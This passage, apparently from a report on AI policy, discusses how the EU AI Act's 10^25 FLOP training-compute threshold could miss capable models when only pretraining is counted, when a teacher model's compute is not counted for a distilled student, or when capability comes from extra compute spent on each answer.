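These gaps matter for laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act places additional requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counted about two new models a month above that level in 2024. GPT-4 is above the threshold, while the much more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 are below it by Epoch AI's estimates. The starting model in the projection would cross it after about six months of fivefold growth under any of the three policies, provided that regulators counted all the compute. If they counted only pretraining,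 a developer could hold pretraining at 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, put all additional compute into reinforcement learning and never cross the threshold. Counting reinforcement learning would prevent this, but a student model could still stay below the threshold if its teacher's compute didn't count. No limit on training compute covers what a model gains from working longer on each answer.
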